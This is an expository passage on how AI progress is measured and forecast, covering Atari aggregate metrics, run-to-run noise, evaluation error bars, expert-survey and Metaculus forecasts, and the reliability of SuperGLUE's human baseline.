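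The optimality gap is the average shortfall from the human baseline, with any score above the baseline counting as a shortfall of zero. If no score is negative, it equals 1 minus the capped mean, where the capped mean is calculated from individual runs instead of each game's average.

The probability of improvement compares two agents by pairing every run of A with every run of B on each game and taking the share of pairs in which A scores higher, with ties counting as half. Averaged over the four games, A's probability of improvement over B is 56%. A win by 1% counts as much as a win by 100%, so this measure indicates how reliable an improvement is, not how large. On Procgen, a set of 16 computer-generated games, the researchers found that several published improvements had only a 50–70% probability of improvement. In one case, the algorithm reported as better had a 40–50% chance of beating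 its predecessor.

### What the IQM leaves out

Agent A has an IQM of exactly 1.00, which is human level, but scores 0 on a quarter of the games. If its scores on the fourth game rose from 0 to 0.5, its IQM would not change, because those two scores would still be in the bottom quarter, but its optimality gap would fall from 0.33 to 0.20.

*Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lim, Sha and colleagues, 2025) shows that the interquartile mean (IQM) removes whole games from Atari 100k results. The IQM drops the top and bottom quarters of runs, usually on the grounds that they contain the lucky and unlucky ones. On Atari 100k, the differences between games are so large that nearly all five runs of the same game fall in the same quarter. Boxing, Crazy Climber and Krull fall in the top quarter, and Private Eye, Seaquest and Freeway in the bottom one. The games removed from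 the bottom are the most important ones to include when claiming general ability.

Lim and colleagues studied agents that learn a model of the game and train inside it. Several matched the human baseline on average, with mean scores of about 1.0, but beat it on only 8 to 11 of the 26 games. The researchers divided the games into the 13 on which four earlier agents had averaged more than 75% of the human score and the other 13. DIAMOND, the agent with the highest overall mean (1.46), scored about 21 times higher on the first group than on the second, where it was the worst of the agents they compared.

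Lim and colleagues propose taking the mean of each half and then the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. An agent with means of 1 and 10 gets 1.8, while one with 5.5 on both gets 5.5. Their diagnosis is more convincing than this remedy, because the division depends on how four particular agents performed, a single game can still dominate the mean of its half, and the measure favours an agent that the same paper introduces. A count of games above human level, or the optimality gap, would show the imbalance without depending on earlier agents.

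Dropping the worst scores can also hide failed runs. *SUN* (2026), which tests methods for exploring mazes, reports that one version ranked second by IQM but fifth by the median of the area covered, because some of its runs collapsed on the two hardest mazes. The paper treats this as a reason to use the IQM, since the IQM describes typical performance. But the collapsed runs may be the most important result for someone who has to rely on the agent. Patterson and colleagues point out that scientists can justify excluding data from poorly performing rats by citing genes known to cause the poor performance, but that reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable justification for removing a bad run.

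Agarwal and colleagues were aware of this. They state that no single measure is enough, and their appendix suggests using the mean of the bottom 25% of runs to measure progress on the hardest tasks. They also noticed that newer agents on the full Atari benchmark tended to rank higher by IQM than by optimality gap, which suggests that these agents were improving on average while getting worse on the games where they scored below humans. The IQM is a good way to decide from a few runs which of two algorithms learns better, but it is a poor basis for claiming that an agent plays Atari at human level.

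### Crossing a threshold by luck

Random error has an extra effect on milestones, because near a threshold even a small error changes the answer from no to yes. Suppose a system's true score is 95% of the human baseline, and each test of it has a standard error of 5 points (the typical size of the random error). The test puts the system above 100% only if the error is more than one standard error in its favour, which happens 16% of the time if errors follow the normal distribution. If five teams test the system independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it above human level is

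1 − 0.84⁵ = 0.58

or 58%. If the teams averaged their five results, the standard error would be 2.2 points and the chance about 1%. A forecasting question that resolves on the first reported crossing depends on the best of the five results, and therefore tends to resolve early.

How early the first report of a crossing comes depends on the speed of progress. If the true score rises by one point a month and one team tests the system each month, there is an 87% chance that the team reports a crossing before it has happened, and the first report typically comes four months early. With five tests a month, it comes about eight months early. If the score rises by five points a month, the chance of a premature report with one test a month falls to 18%. Faster progress reduces the effect of noise, as it does the effect of a higher baseline.

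Requiring the whole 95% interval to be above the baseline causes the opposite error. With a standard error of 5 points, the measured score must reach about 110%, and a system exactly at human level would pass one test in forty. It seems better to fix the number of runs in advance and use their average, though this is still imperfect if teams keep repeating the whole set of runs until one set passes.

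Yes-or-no results also require many more runs than scores do. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares two kinds of neural network on small grid-world puzzles. Their final success rates were easy to compare reliably, but comparing how often each network "acquired" the skill, as defined by a fixed rule, took 93 runs to detect a difference of 10 percentage points and 369 to detect a difference of 5. No number of runs would have been enough for some claims, because the test used only 64 maps and the choice of maps added more uncertainty than those claims allowed.

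### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The recommendations have become standard in much of the field. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, teaches the IQM, performance profiles and the probability of improvement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests agents on modified Atari games and uses the IQM with 95% stratified bootstrap intervals as its main measure.

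The number of runs has changed less. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) used five runs per game on Atari 100k. It reported an IQM of 0.96 for its new agent, 0.84 for an existing agent called BBF and 0.72 for an enlarged BBF, with bootstrap intervals and a performance profile. The new agent beat BBF on 15 of the 26 games. An IQM of 0.96 from five runs is close to the example above, where luck can easily decide whether a system lands above or below the human baseline.

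Feigenbaum and colleagues say BBF achieved superhuman performance on this benchmark in 2023. To save computation, they trained it with a quarter as many learning updates per step as it needs for its best results. Whether BBF counts as superhuman therefore depends partly on the computing budget, and the interval around 0.84 doesn't include the budget's effect.

Some critics doubt that better statistics can fix this kind of comparison. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, conclude that rigorous benchmarking in reinforcement learning often takes too much computation to carry out, and argue for supplementing it with other kinds of experiments. Jordan and others had earlier proposed 1,000 to 10,000 runs per task. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends paying less attention to overall scores and analysing results game by game. That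 wouldn't make any single score more certain, but readers could see which games an agent fails.

### Error bars in language-model tests

A company usually trains a large language model once, so the randomness in its scores comes mostly from testing. The questions are a small sample of those the examiners could have asked, and a model that picks its words partly at random gives different answers on different attempts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapted standard sampling statistics to these tests, including methods for comparing two models on the same questions and for choosing how many questions to use.

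A score of 30% has a standard error of about 8 points on a test of 30 questions and 2 points on a test of 500. AIME, a mathematics competition that AI developers often use as a benchmark, has 30 questions. One changed answer moves the score by more than three points, and according to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), two attempts by the same model can differ by as much as fifteen points. The usual formulas may also be unreliable on so few questions. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) cites a position paper in which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova advise against using the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

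*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested small models that developers had trained further to improve their reasoning. The original model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between attempts. Three further-trained versions, called Open-RS, averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, with standard deviations of 4.6 to 7.7 points. Any of the four could have ranked first on a single attempt. On a larger test, MATH500, the standard deviations were all below 2 points. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) notes that most comparisons on AIME 2025 still use a single attempt per question, and that even two sets of five attempts can differ.

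Fine-tuning adds its own randomness. *Phantom Gains* (2026) repeated one self-improvement method with three seeds and tested the results on the same 175 problems. With the first seed, the model learned to solve 20 new problems and lost the ability to solve 11, which a team that had run only that seed would have reported as an improvement. With the other two seeds, the model lost more problems than it gained, gaining 19 and losing 29 in one run and gaining 18 and losing 24 in the other.

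The number of runs a comparison needs follows from a standard formula. To detect a true difference Δ between two systems in 80% of experiments, with the usual 5% significance level, each system needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation from run to run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, measured a σ of about 5 points. A gain of 5 points then takes 16 runs per system, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points, a common size in published work, takes 99. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs.

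AI agents that carry out long tasks have more opportunities to go wrong. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs, so a reported gain of 2 or 3 points may be noise. According to the summary in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), they found that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Scores vary far more on single tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. METR's time horizons, which also depend on agents finishing long tasks, have wide uncertainty intervals.

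Errors of this size are small compared with the jumps that frontier models have made since 2025. Noise cannot plausibly explain a rise from 5% to over 90% on a hard mathematics test. The errors matter for close rankings and for estimating when a score passes a fixed threshold.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that scores also vary with the wording of the prompt, the model that grades the answers, and the setting that controls how random the output is. Confidence intervals usually omit this variation, and adding questions doesn't reduce it. A test with thousands of questions but only one prompt can therefore give a score a narrow interval even if another reasonable prompt would move the score to the other side of the human baseline.

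## Forecasting the Atari milestones: expert surveys and Metaculus

In May and June 2016, about a year after DQN became famous, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. They contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 352 replied. Each respondent saw only some of the milestones, so a typical milestone received about 40 answers. The results appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

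Two of the milestones concerned Atari. The first was to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". The second was to outperform human novices on half of Atari games after only 20 minutes of training play, again with no game-specific knowledge. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could implement it within a year if it chose to. In the combined forecasts, the first milestone had an even chance of being feasible within 8.8 years (early 2025) and the second within 6.6 years (early 2023).

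The novice milestone is hard to judge from published results. Atari 100k gives an agent about two hours of play, nearly six times the milestone's 20-minute limit, and uses the games tester as its baseline. An agent that beat the tester on half the games after 20 minutes would clearly qualify, but one that fell short might still beat novices, and the standard benchmark has no novice scores to compare it with.

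### Did Agent57 meet the wording?

Katja Grace, who led the survey, examined the first milestone on 1 April 2020, just after DeepMind announced Agent57. In *Atari early* (Grace, 2020), she compared the announcement with the survey's wording phrase by phrase.

"Professional game testers" was the easiest part of the milestone to assess. For 49 of the 57 games, the human baseline came from DeepMind's professional tester, and Grace assumed that the other eight baselines met a similar standard. A quick search turned up higher human scores online for a few games, though the tester's short episodes may account for some of the difference. The milestone doesn't specify how skilled the testers must be, so outperforming a mediocre one is enough to resolve it.

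"No game-specific knowledge" is more ambiguous. Agent57 trained separately on each game and acquired plenty of knowledge specific to it. Grace took the phrase to mean knowledge that the designers build in, found none in Agent57, and invited better-informed readers to disagree. A 2019 follow-up survey removed most of the ambiguity by specifying a system that had learned all the games from scratch, without human demonstrations.

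"All Atari games" fits worst, because hundreds of games exist for the Atari 2600 alone. But the benchmark's creators had drawn 50 of the 57 games at random from 123 eligible ones. Fifty successes on fifty random games would normally imply, with 95% confidence, that an agent can beat the tester on at least 94% of the eligible games. That figure is too high here, because researchers had spent eight years building agents with these games in mind. Grace acknowledged the problem, but thought a good lab could probably close any remaining gap within the year that the definition of "feasible" allows. She concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible.

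That seems right, and how we judge the forecasts does not depend much on it. Even if Agent57's margin in Skiing is too narrow to count, MEME beat the tester on all 57 games in 2022, which is still earlier than any of the dates researchers have calculated from the survey answers for a 50% chance of reaching the milestone.

If the baseline were world records, the same forecast would look slightly too optimistic instead of five years too late. The survey's even-chance date was early 2025, and agents had still not matched the record on every game by August 2025. But it would be unfair to score the respondents that way, because they would presumably have given later dates if Grace and colleagues had asked about record holders.

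### Five years late or thirteen

How late the forecasts were depends on how the individual answers are combined into one date. About half the respondents got a fixed-probabilities question, which asked how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The others got a fixed-years question, which asked for the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace counts 19 answers to the first version and 20 to the second. In both, the median respondent gave a 50% chance within ten years, or by 2026.

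Grace and colleagues used a different method in the published survey. They fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers, then averaged the respondents' probabilities for each year. A gamma curve rises smoothly from 0 to 100% and is defined by two numbers, its shape and its scale, which stretches it along the time axis. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the 2016 answers alongside those from their own 2019 survey. They also fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's answers, but then took the median shape and the median scale separately and drew a single curve from those two numbers. They reported results from the older method as well. The dates below are in decimal years, so 2033.7 means late 2033.

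| | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 answers, mean probabilities | 2019.6 | 2025.3 | 2038.0 |
| 2016 answers, median parameters | 2027.5 | 2033.7 | 2042.0 |
| 2019 answers, mean probabilities | 2021.2 | 2023.0 | 2026.3 |
| 2019 answers, median parameters | 2022.7 | 2024.3 | 2026.4 |

Agent57 arrived in March 2020 (2020.2). Both rows use the same answers from the same 2016 respondents, but they differ on how early that was. In the first row, the chance of a result by that date was more than 25%, so Agent57 was early but not surprising. In the second row, it came more than thirteen years before the 50% date and seven years before the 25% date.

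An invented example shows how this can happen. Two forecasters both see an even chance in ten years, but one is very unsure (shape 1, scale 14.4) and the other is confident (shape 10, scale 1.03). Averaging their probabilities gives 50% at ten years, because both curves pass through that point. The median of two numbers is their average, so the median-parameter curve has a shape of 5.5 and a scale of 7.7. It reaches 50% after 40 years, even though both forecasters put that point at ten.

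The 2016 Atari answers contain a similar mixture. Respondents asked for dates gave median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance and 17.5 years for a 90% chance. Those asked for probabilities gave median answers of 60% within 20 years and 90% within 50 years. The two versions of the question are logically equivalent, but Grace and colleagues found that answers differed between them in all their forecasting questions. Both groups had a median answer of ten years, yet their joint date was seventeen years away. Much of that gap probably comes from combining the steep curves of the date version with the shallow curves of the probability version.

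Zhang and colleagues chose median parameters because the method is less sensitive to outliers and, according to evidence they cite, gives more accurate forecasts. They disclose that this departed from their preregistered analysis plan. The two methods nearly agree on some questions, and on others the median parameters give the earlier date (2022.4 against 2024.7 for telephone banking). For Atari, though, the median parameters gave a date more than seven years later than the median answer to either version of the question, so that date is a poor summary of what these respondents believed.

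The averaged curve has a weakness too, since a few respondents with high early probabilities can shift it earlier. The median respondent to the fixed-probabilities question gave only a 10% chance by 2021, while the averaged curve had passed 25% by mid-2019.

No method can make up for the small number of answers. Zhang and colleagues list 18 usable answers to the fixed-probabilities version. They range from 2 to 40 years for a 50% chance, and the middle half fall between 5 and 14 years. With so few answers, that middle range is also roughly the 95% confidence interval for the median, so another group of 18 researchers could easily have given a median date for a 50% chance anywhere from 2021 to 2030.

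### Did researchers change their minds?

Zhang and colleagues report that forecasts for 13 of 18 milestones moved earlier between 2016 and 2019, but their supplementary figures show only 7 moving earlier under the older method. The Atari date moved forward by nine years with median parameters and by two with mean probabilities. The surveys also worded the question differently. The 2016 survey asked when a milestone would be feasible, while the 2019 survey asked when it would be "achieved and made public". A lab may never demonstrate something it could do, so the newer wording should produce later dates even if nobody's opinion has changed.

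The 2019 respondents still forecast the Atari result too late, even though most answered only about six months before it. Fifteen respondents estimated the chance of it happening within one year. Their median estimate was 10%, although the mean was 31%.

Atari was atypical of the 2016 milestones, at least at first. Zhang and colleagues calculated from their median-parameter curves that about 3.9 milestones should have been met by the start of 2022. They counted two, Atari and poker, a gap that chance could explain. With mean probabilities, 17 of the 20 milestones in their comparison had at least a 25% chance of being met by then, and two of those had at least a 50% chance, so the expected number was at least 4.75. Using mean probabilities therefore makes the respondents look less wrong about Atari but more overoptimistic about the other milestones.

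The count of two also reflects strict resolution criteria. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked in the top 0.15% of players on the European StarCraft server, but the milestone required beating the best. Zhang and colleagues thought language models might already be able to write the history essay or answer the factual questions, but did not know of anyone who had tested this. Angry Birds, which respondents had expected to fall soonest, remained unsolved, possibly because only academic labs with modest resources had tried.

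### Montezuma's Revenge and "weakly general AI"

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction, has a well-known question about when "weakly general AI" will become publicly known. The name suggests a broad judgement, but the resolution criteria are a list of specific tests for a single unified system. They include:

- reliably passing a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a prize for chatbots that judges mistake for people;
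- scoring at the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data;
- learning Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and exploring all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

At 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames. MEME needed up to 18 times as many per game to beat the tester on all 57 games. A high score would not meet the criterion, which counts rooms explored rather than points. The same system must also take the exam and hold the conversation, which an agent trained only on Atari cannot do.

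A question that requires several achievements is at most as likely to resolve by a given date as its least likely part. If forecasters gave AI a 95% chance of passing the conversation and the exam by some date but only a 40% chance of passing the game, the probability for the whole question could be at most 40%. Better exam results would then barely change the forecast.

People who bet on the question seem to have seen it this way. When the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, the Metaculus date was 18 October 2025. One trader bet no, citing Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified system" requirement. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about OpenAI's web-browsing agent, argues that GPT-3 and Agent57 had resolved the question "in spirit" in 2020. The question was still open five years later, which the post attributes to the requirement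 that one system do everything, including learn Montezuma's Revenge.

To measure how many years the criterion adds, we would need a second question that is identical except for the game. The closest is a stricter question about the game alone, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which allows less than 30 minutes of play. In May 2025, its median forecast was 29 January 2026, from 61 forecasters, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2025 to May 2027. The median was six months sooner, 27 July 2025, in an earlier snapshot with 58 forecasters.

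These dates are close to the one for weakly general AI, although 30 minutes is one two-hundredth of 100 hours. The forecasters apparently did not think that learning the game was decades away, or even especially hard for a specialized agent. Getting a general system to do it is probably harder, since *AtariBench* found that general models still trail specialized agents on most Atari games. This gap is a real limitation as well as a technicality. Incentives may also matter, as with Angry Birds, since a company gains little by spending its computing budget on a game from 1984.

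So the Metaculus date is useful for estimating when one system will pass this list of tests. It is a poor guide to when AI will be generally capable, because a system could do a large share of office work without passing all of them.

### Which misses a definition can explain

A forecast can be wrong because AI progressed faster than expected or because the question measured something other than what the forecaster had in mind. Recent forecasts have often been wrong for the first reason. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

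The clearest misses are on benchmarks where the forecast and the result use the same scale. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but the best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before that. Both benchmarks report the share of problems solved, so their scores involve no normalization or choice of human baseline. Different software or extra attempts might explain a few points, but not the 62-point gap on FrontierMath.

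The same is true of the largest miss. A survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematics problem on par with a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, and Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Small samples and pooling methods can move a survey date by several years, as they did for Atari, but they can't account for a 28-year error.

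Definitions could explain some of the smaller misses. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. A slightly different rule about what counts as assistance could produce that gap. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026. "Annualized" leaves some room for interpretation, but the companies had already reached $100 billion in July, with five months to go.

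Todd traces part of the error to reading percentages on the wrong scale. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a two-point gain will expect another two points, but the trend implies another doubling. This rule must fail near the top, since a score of 60% cannot double. Here the benchmark was sound, and the forecasters misread its early scores. The other main cause was that progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts often assumed a pace between the old trend and the new one.

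Forecasters did not underestimate everything. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found a similar split in an earlier set of forecasts. Forecasts on the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved showed no overall bias, but they were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and numbers of publications. These errors cancelled out in the overall result, much as a mean over Atari games can hide six failures. Prieto also doubted that some of the other categories were very informative about AI, since one question tracked supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations.

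Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and they revised that to about 75% in July 2026. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd.

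The 65% figure depends on how the predictions were aggregated. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, which they considered the better indicator. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. At 65% of the predicted pace, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months, and at 84% it takes about 14 months.

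## SuperGLUE and BIG-bench: human lines and sudden jumps

Benchmarks of English language understanding went through the same cycle as Atari, but faster. Models passed the human baseline on GLUE, a set of nine tasks from 2018, in about a year. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, set that baseline by paying non-experts to learn each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. The workers averaged 87.1, which Nangia and Bowman called a conservative estimate. The best model score rose from 70.0 at GLUE's launch to 83.9 in May 2019 and 88.4 by early July. GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, came out in May 2019, and models passed its human baseline 20 months later.

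### How SuperGLUE got its human score

For *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) asked other researchers to propose harder tasks and received about 30 suggestions. They tested people and BERT, a Google language model from 2018, on the promising ones and dropped several on which BERT beat or nearly matched people. On one of these, a paraphrase recognition task, BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%. At launch, people led the best baseline model by nearly 20 points on the eight remaining tasks. Choosing tasks this way makes sense for a benchmark meant to leave room for progress, but the resulting gap does not show how far models trailed people at language in general.

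SuperGLUE's human score of 89.8 is an average over groups of people who worked under different conditions. For four tasks, Wang and colleagues took the human score from earlier papers. For the other four, they hired crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk at about $23.75 an hour. Each worker first practised on up to 30 examples, checking every answer against the key, and only those who scored at or above the median went on to the test. Five workers then answered each test question, usually from a random sample of 100, and the majority answer counted as the human one.

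A majority vote can be far more accurate than the individual voters. If five workers are each right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. Real mistakes overlap because some questions confuse everyone, so the benefit is smaller. The human baseline on these four tasks is the score of a committee of better-than-median workers, so a typical individual would probably score lower.

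### A lead that came from one task

Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human average on SuperGLUE in early January 2021. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports 89.9 for a single model and 90.3 for an ensemble, which combines the answers of several models. According to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*, a Google system called T5 + Meena had also passed the human average by then. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that a higher average did not mean that AI had surpassed people on every task. Shavrina and Malykh list task scores that show how far AI was from doing so.

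| Task | People | DeBERTa | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 89.0 | 90.4 | +1.4 |
| What a speaker is committed to (CB) | 97.4 | 96.7 | −0.7 |
| Cause and effect (COPA) | 100 | 98.4 | −1.6 |
| Multi-sentence reading (MultiRC) | 66.9 | 76.0 | +9.1 |
| Missing names in news stories (ReCoRD) | 91.5 | 94.3 | +2.8 |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 93.6 | 93.2 | −0.4 |
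| Word senses (WiC) | 80.0 | 77.5 | −2.5 |
| What a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 100 | 95.9 | −4.1 |
| Average | 89.8 | 90.3 | +0.5 |

DeBERTa beat people on three of the eight tasks, and it leads on average score only because of MultiRC. Without that task, people lead 93.1 to 92.3. If people had scored just over four points higher on MultiRC, they would have kept first place overall.

The human average is also too imprecise for the January 2021 scores to show whether DeBERTa or people were ahead, even on these tasks. People answered only 100 of the 3,245 BoolQ questions, so their score of 89.0 has a standard error of about 3 points. Combining the sampling errors of all eight tasks gives the human average a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, which is larger than either of DeBERTa's leads.

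### Pay, practice and the answer key

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined how SuperGLUE and SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, measured human performance in natural language understanding (NLU). Participants' pay varied more than sixfold within SuperGLUE. The 2,257 crowdworkers who did the ReCoRD task earned about $3.60 an hour, and nobody reported what the four native speakers who did MultiRC earned. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain part of the models' lead on ReCoRD. This is plausible, but they had no experiment that varied the pay.

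The human scores were also calculated in different ways. Most tasks used a majority vote, but WiC averaged individuals' scores. The first version of SQuAD treated one worker's answer as the human answer and the other workers' answers as the answer key, which probably understated human performance.

Declerck and colleagues also found mistakes in the answer keys. In a MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion, the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. Half of the MultiRC score comes from exact match, which gives credit for a question only if every answer option is marked correctly. A reader who marks both options the same way because they mean the same thing gets no exact-match credit. A faulty key lowers models' scores too, but models train on thousands of examples from the same dataset and can learn its quirks. In the CB task, for example, the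 right label often depends on whether the text repeats a phrase or negates it.

The task in WiC is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. At a language-technology conference in Copenhagen, 25 participants answered six of its questions, and the majority disagreed with the official answer on three of them. In one, the official answer is that "fall" has the same meaning in "Fall asleep" and "She fell to pieces after she lost her work", but participants rejected this by 17 to 7. Six questions are too few to estimate an error rate for the whole test, but the results suggest that part of the gap between the human score of 80 and a perfect 100 comes from disagreement about what counts as a different meaning.

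Nangia and Bowman had found something similar on GLUE. Declerck and colleagues report that when Nangia and Bowman kept only the questions on which all five workers agreed, people's advantage over models grew by more than three points on average. Some models scored lower on these clear questions than on the full test, a sign that they had learned patterns in the ambiguous or mislabelled ones.

Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman language understanding, or that people were still better. The case for the models was already stronger than in 2021, at least on these tasks. On the scores Declerck and colleagues list for the seven tasks other than MultiRC, the top system, Vega v2, averages 93.6 and people average 92.9. (The human average differs from the earlier 93.1 because their list gives only one measure for tasks that have two.) Leaving out MultiRC,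 the most doubtful task, therefore delays the date when models pass the human average by a little over two years at most. Developers had trained these specialized systems on each task. General chatbots were still weaker in early 2023, when ChatGPT scored 58 on COPA, where guessing gives 50 and people score 100.

### What a human baseline should report

SuperGLUE was more careful than many later benchmarks. In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues used a checklist to review 115 human baselines from tests of large AI models, and concluded that the usual methods lacked the rigor and documentation needed to compare people and AI reliably. Romero and colleagues cite two problems from such reviews, small convenience samples and no reported uncertainty, and both apply to SuperGLUE's 100-question samples.

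Some reporting standards now cover human baselines in detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developers recruited them. Reports must also describe the resources participants could use and any differences between the human test and the AI test. If there is no human baseline, the developer must explain why and provide another reference point.

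Declerck and colleagues would add hourly pay, training and, most usefully, each person's individual answers. With the individual answers, anyone could replace SuperGLUE's majority-vote score with that of a typical worker or the best one, and check whether the model still led. ARC Prize's human panels, which provide the human baseline for the ARC-AGI puzzles, involve the same choice of whose score to use as the reference.

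### Why newer benchmarks look steeper

A widely reproduced kind of chart draws one line for each benchmark, all rising from the same depth towards a shared human level. Our World in Data's version, which sets people at 0 and the first AI result at −100, uses the formula

position = 100 × (score − human score) / (human score − first AI score)

The lines for recent benchmarks usually rise more steeply than those for older ones. The formula would produce this difference even if AI progress were constant. Readers often take the steeper lines as evidence that progress is speeding up, which may be true but doesn't follow from the lines alone.

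Suppose people score 80 on a test and models improve by 10 points a year, starting from 20. If researchers publish the test in the first year, its line takes six years to reach the human level. If they publish it three years later, the first AI result is 50 and the line takes three years. After normalization, the second line is twice as steep, although both describe the same models improving at the same rate. Benchmark designers tend to publish tests that current models fail but can make some progress on, so later benchmarks often start with stronger models.

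The choice of first model also changes the normalized scores. On GLUE, BERT's score of 80.2 is at −40 if the line starts from the 70.0 at launch, and at −29 if it starts from 63.7, the strongest simple baseline that Wang and colleagues mention. The SuperGLUE launch paper includes both BERT, at 69.0, and a much simpler method that averages word meanings, at 44.3. If BERT is the first result, the line rises by about 102 units between the launch and DeBERTa's 90.3. If the simpler method is at −100, BERT starts at −46 and the same improvement is only 47 units.

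Neither choice changes when the line crosses zero, so the crossing dates in such a chart are more informative than the slopes, as long as the human baselines are sound. To compare rates of progress across benchmarks, a forecaster needs a common scale, which the combined capability indices covered later are meant to provide.

### Sudden jumps on BIG-bench

The scoring rule can distort a trend even without a human baseline. BIG-bench, released in 2022, collects more than 200 tasks from many researchers. On some of them, small and slightly larger language models did no better than guessing, but a still larger model did much better. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not predict it.

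On a set of arithmetic problems, including three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude. Scores then rose sharply in the model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). WiC, the word-sense task from SuperGLUE, was even more misleading for forecasters. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but used about eight times as much training computation, later beat chance on the same task.

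The size at which an ability appears is not fixed. The 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks. GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA had scored close to chance on the same tasks, though both were more than twice as large. Wei and colleagues thought that better training data and differences in design might explain this. A forecaster who assumed that these tasks required more than 175 billion parameters would have predicted too late a date.

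### Ten steps in a row

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability *p*¹⁰. Each row of the table halves the error rate of the row above.

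| Accuracy per step | Steps right, on average | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.975 | 9.75 | 78% |

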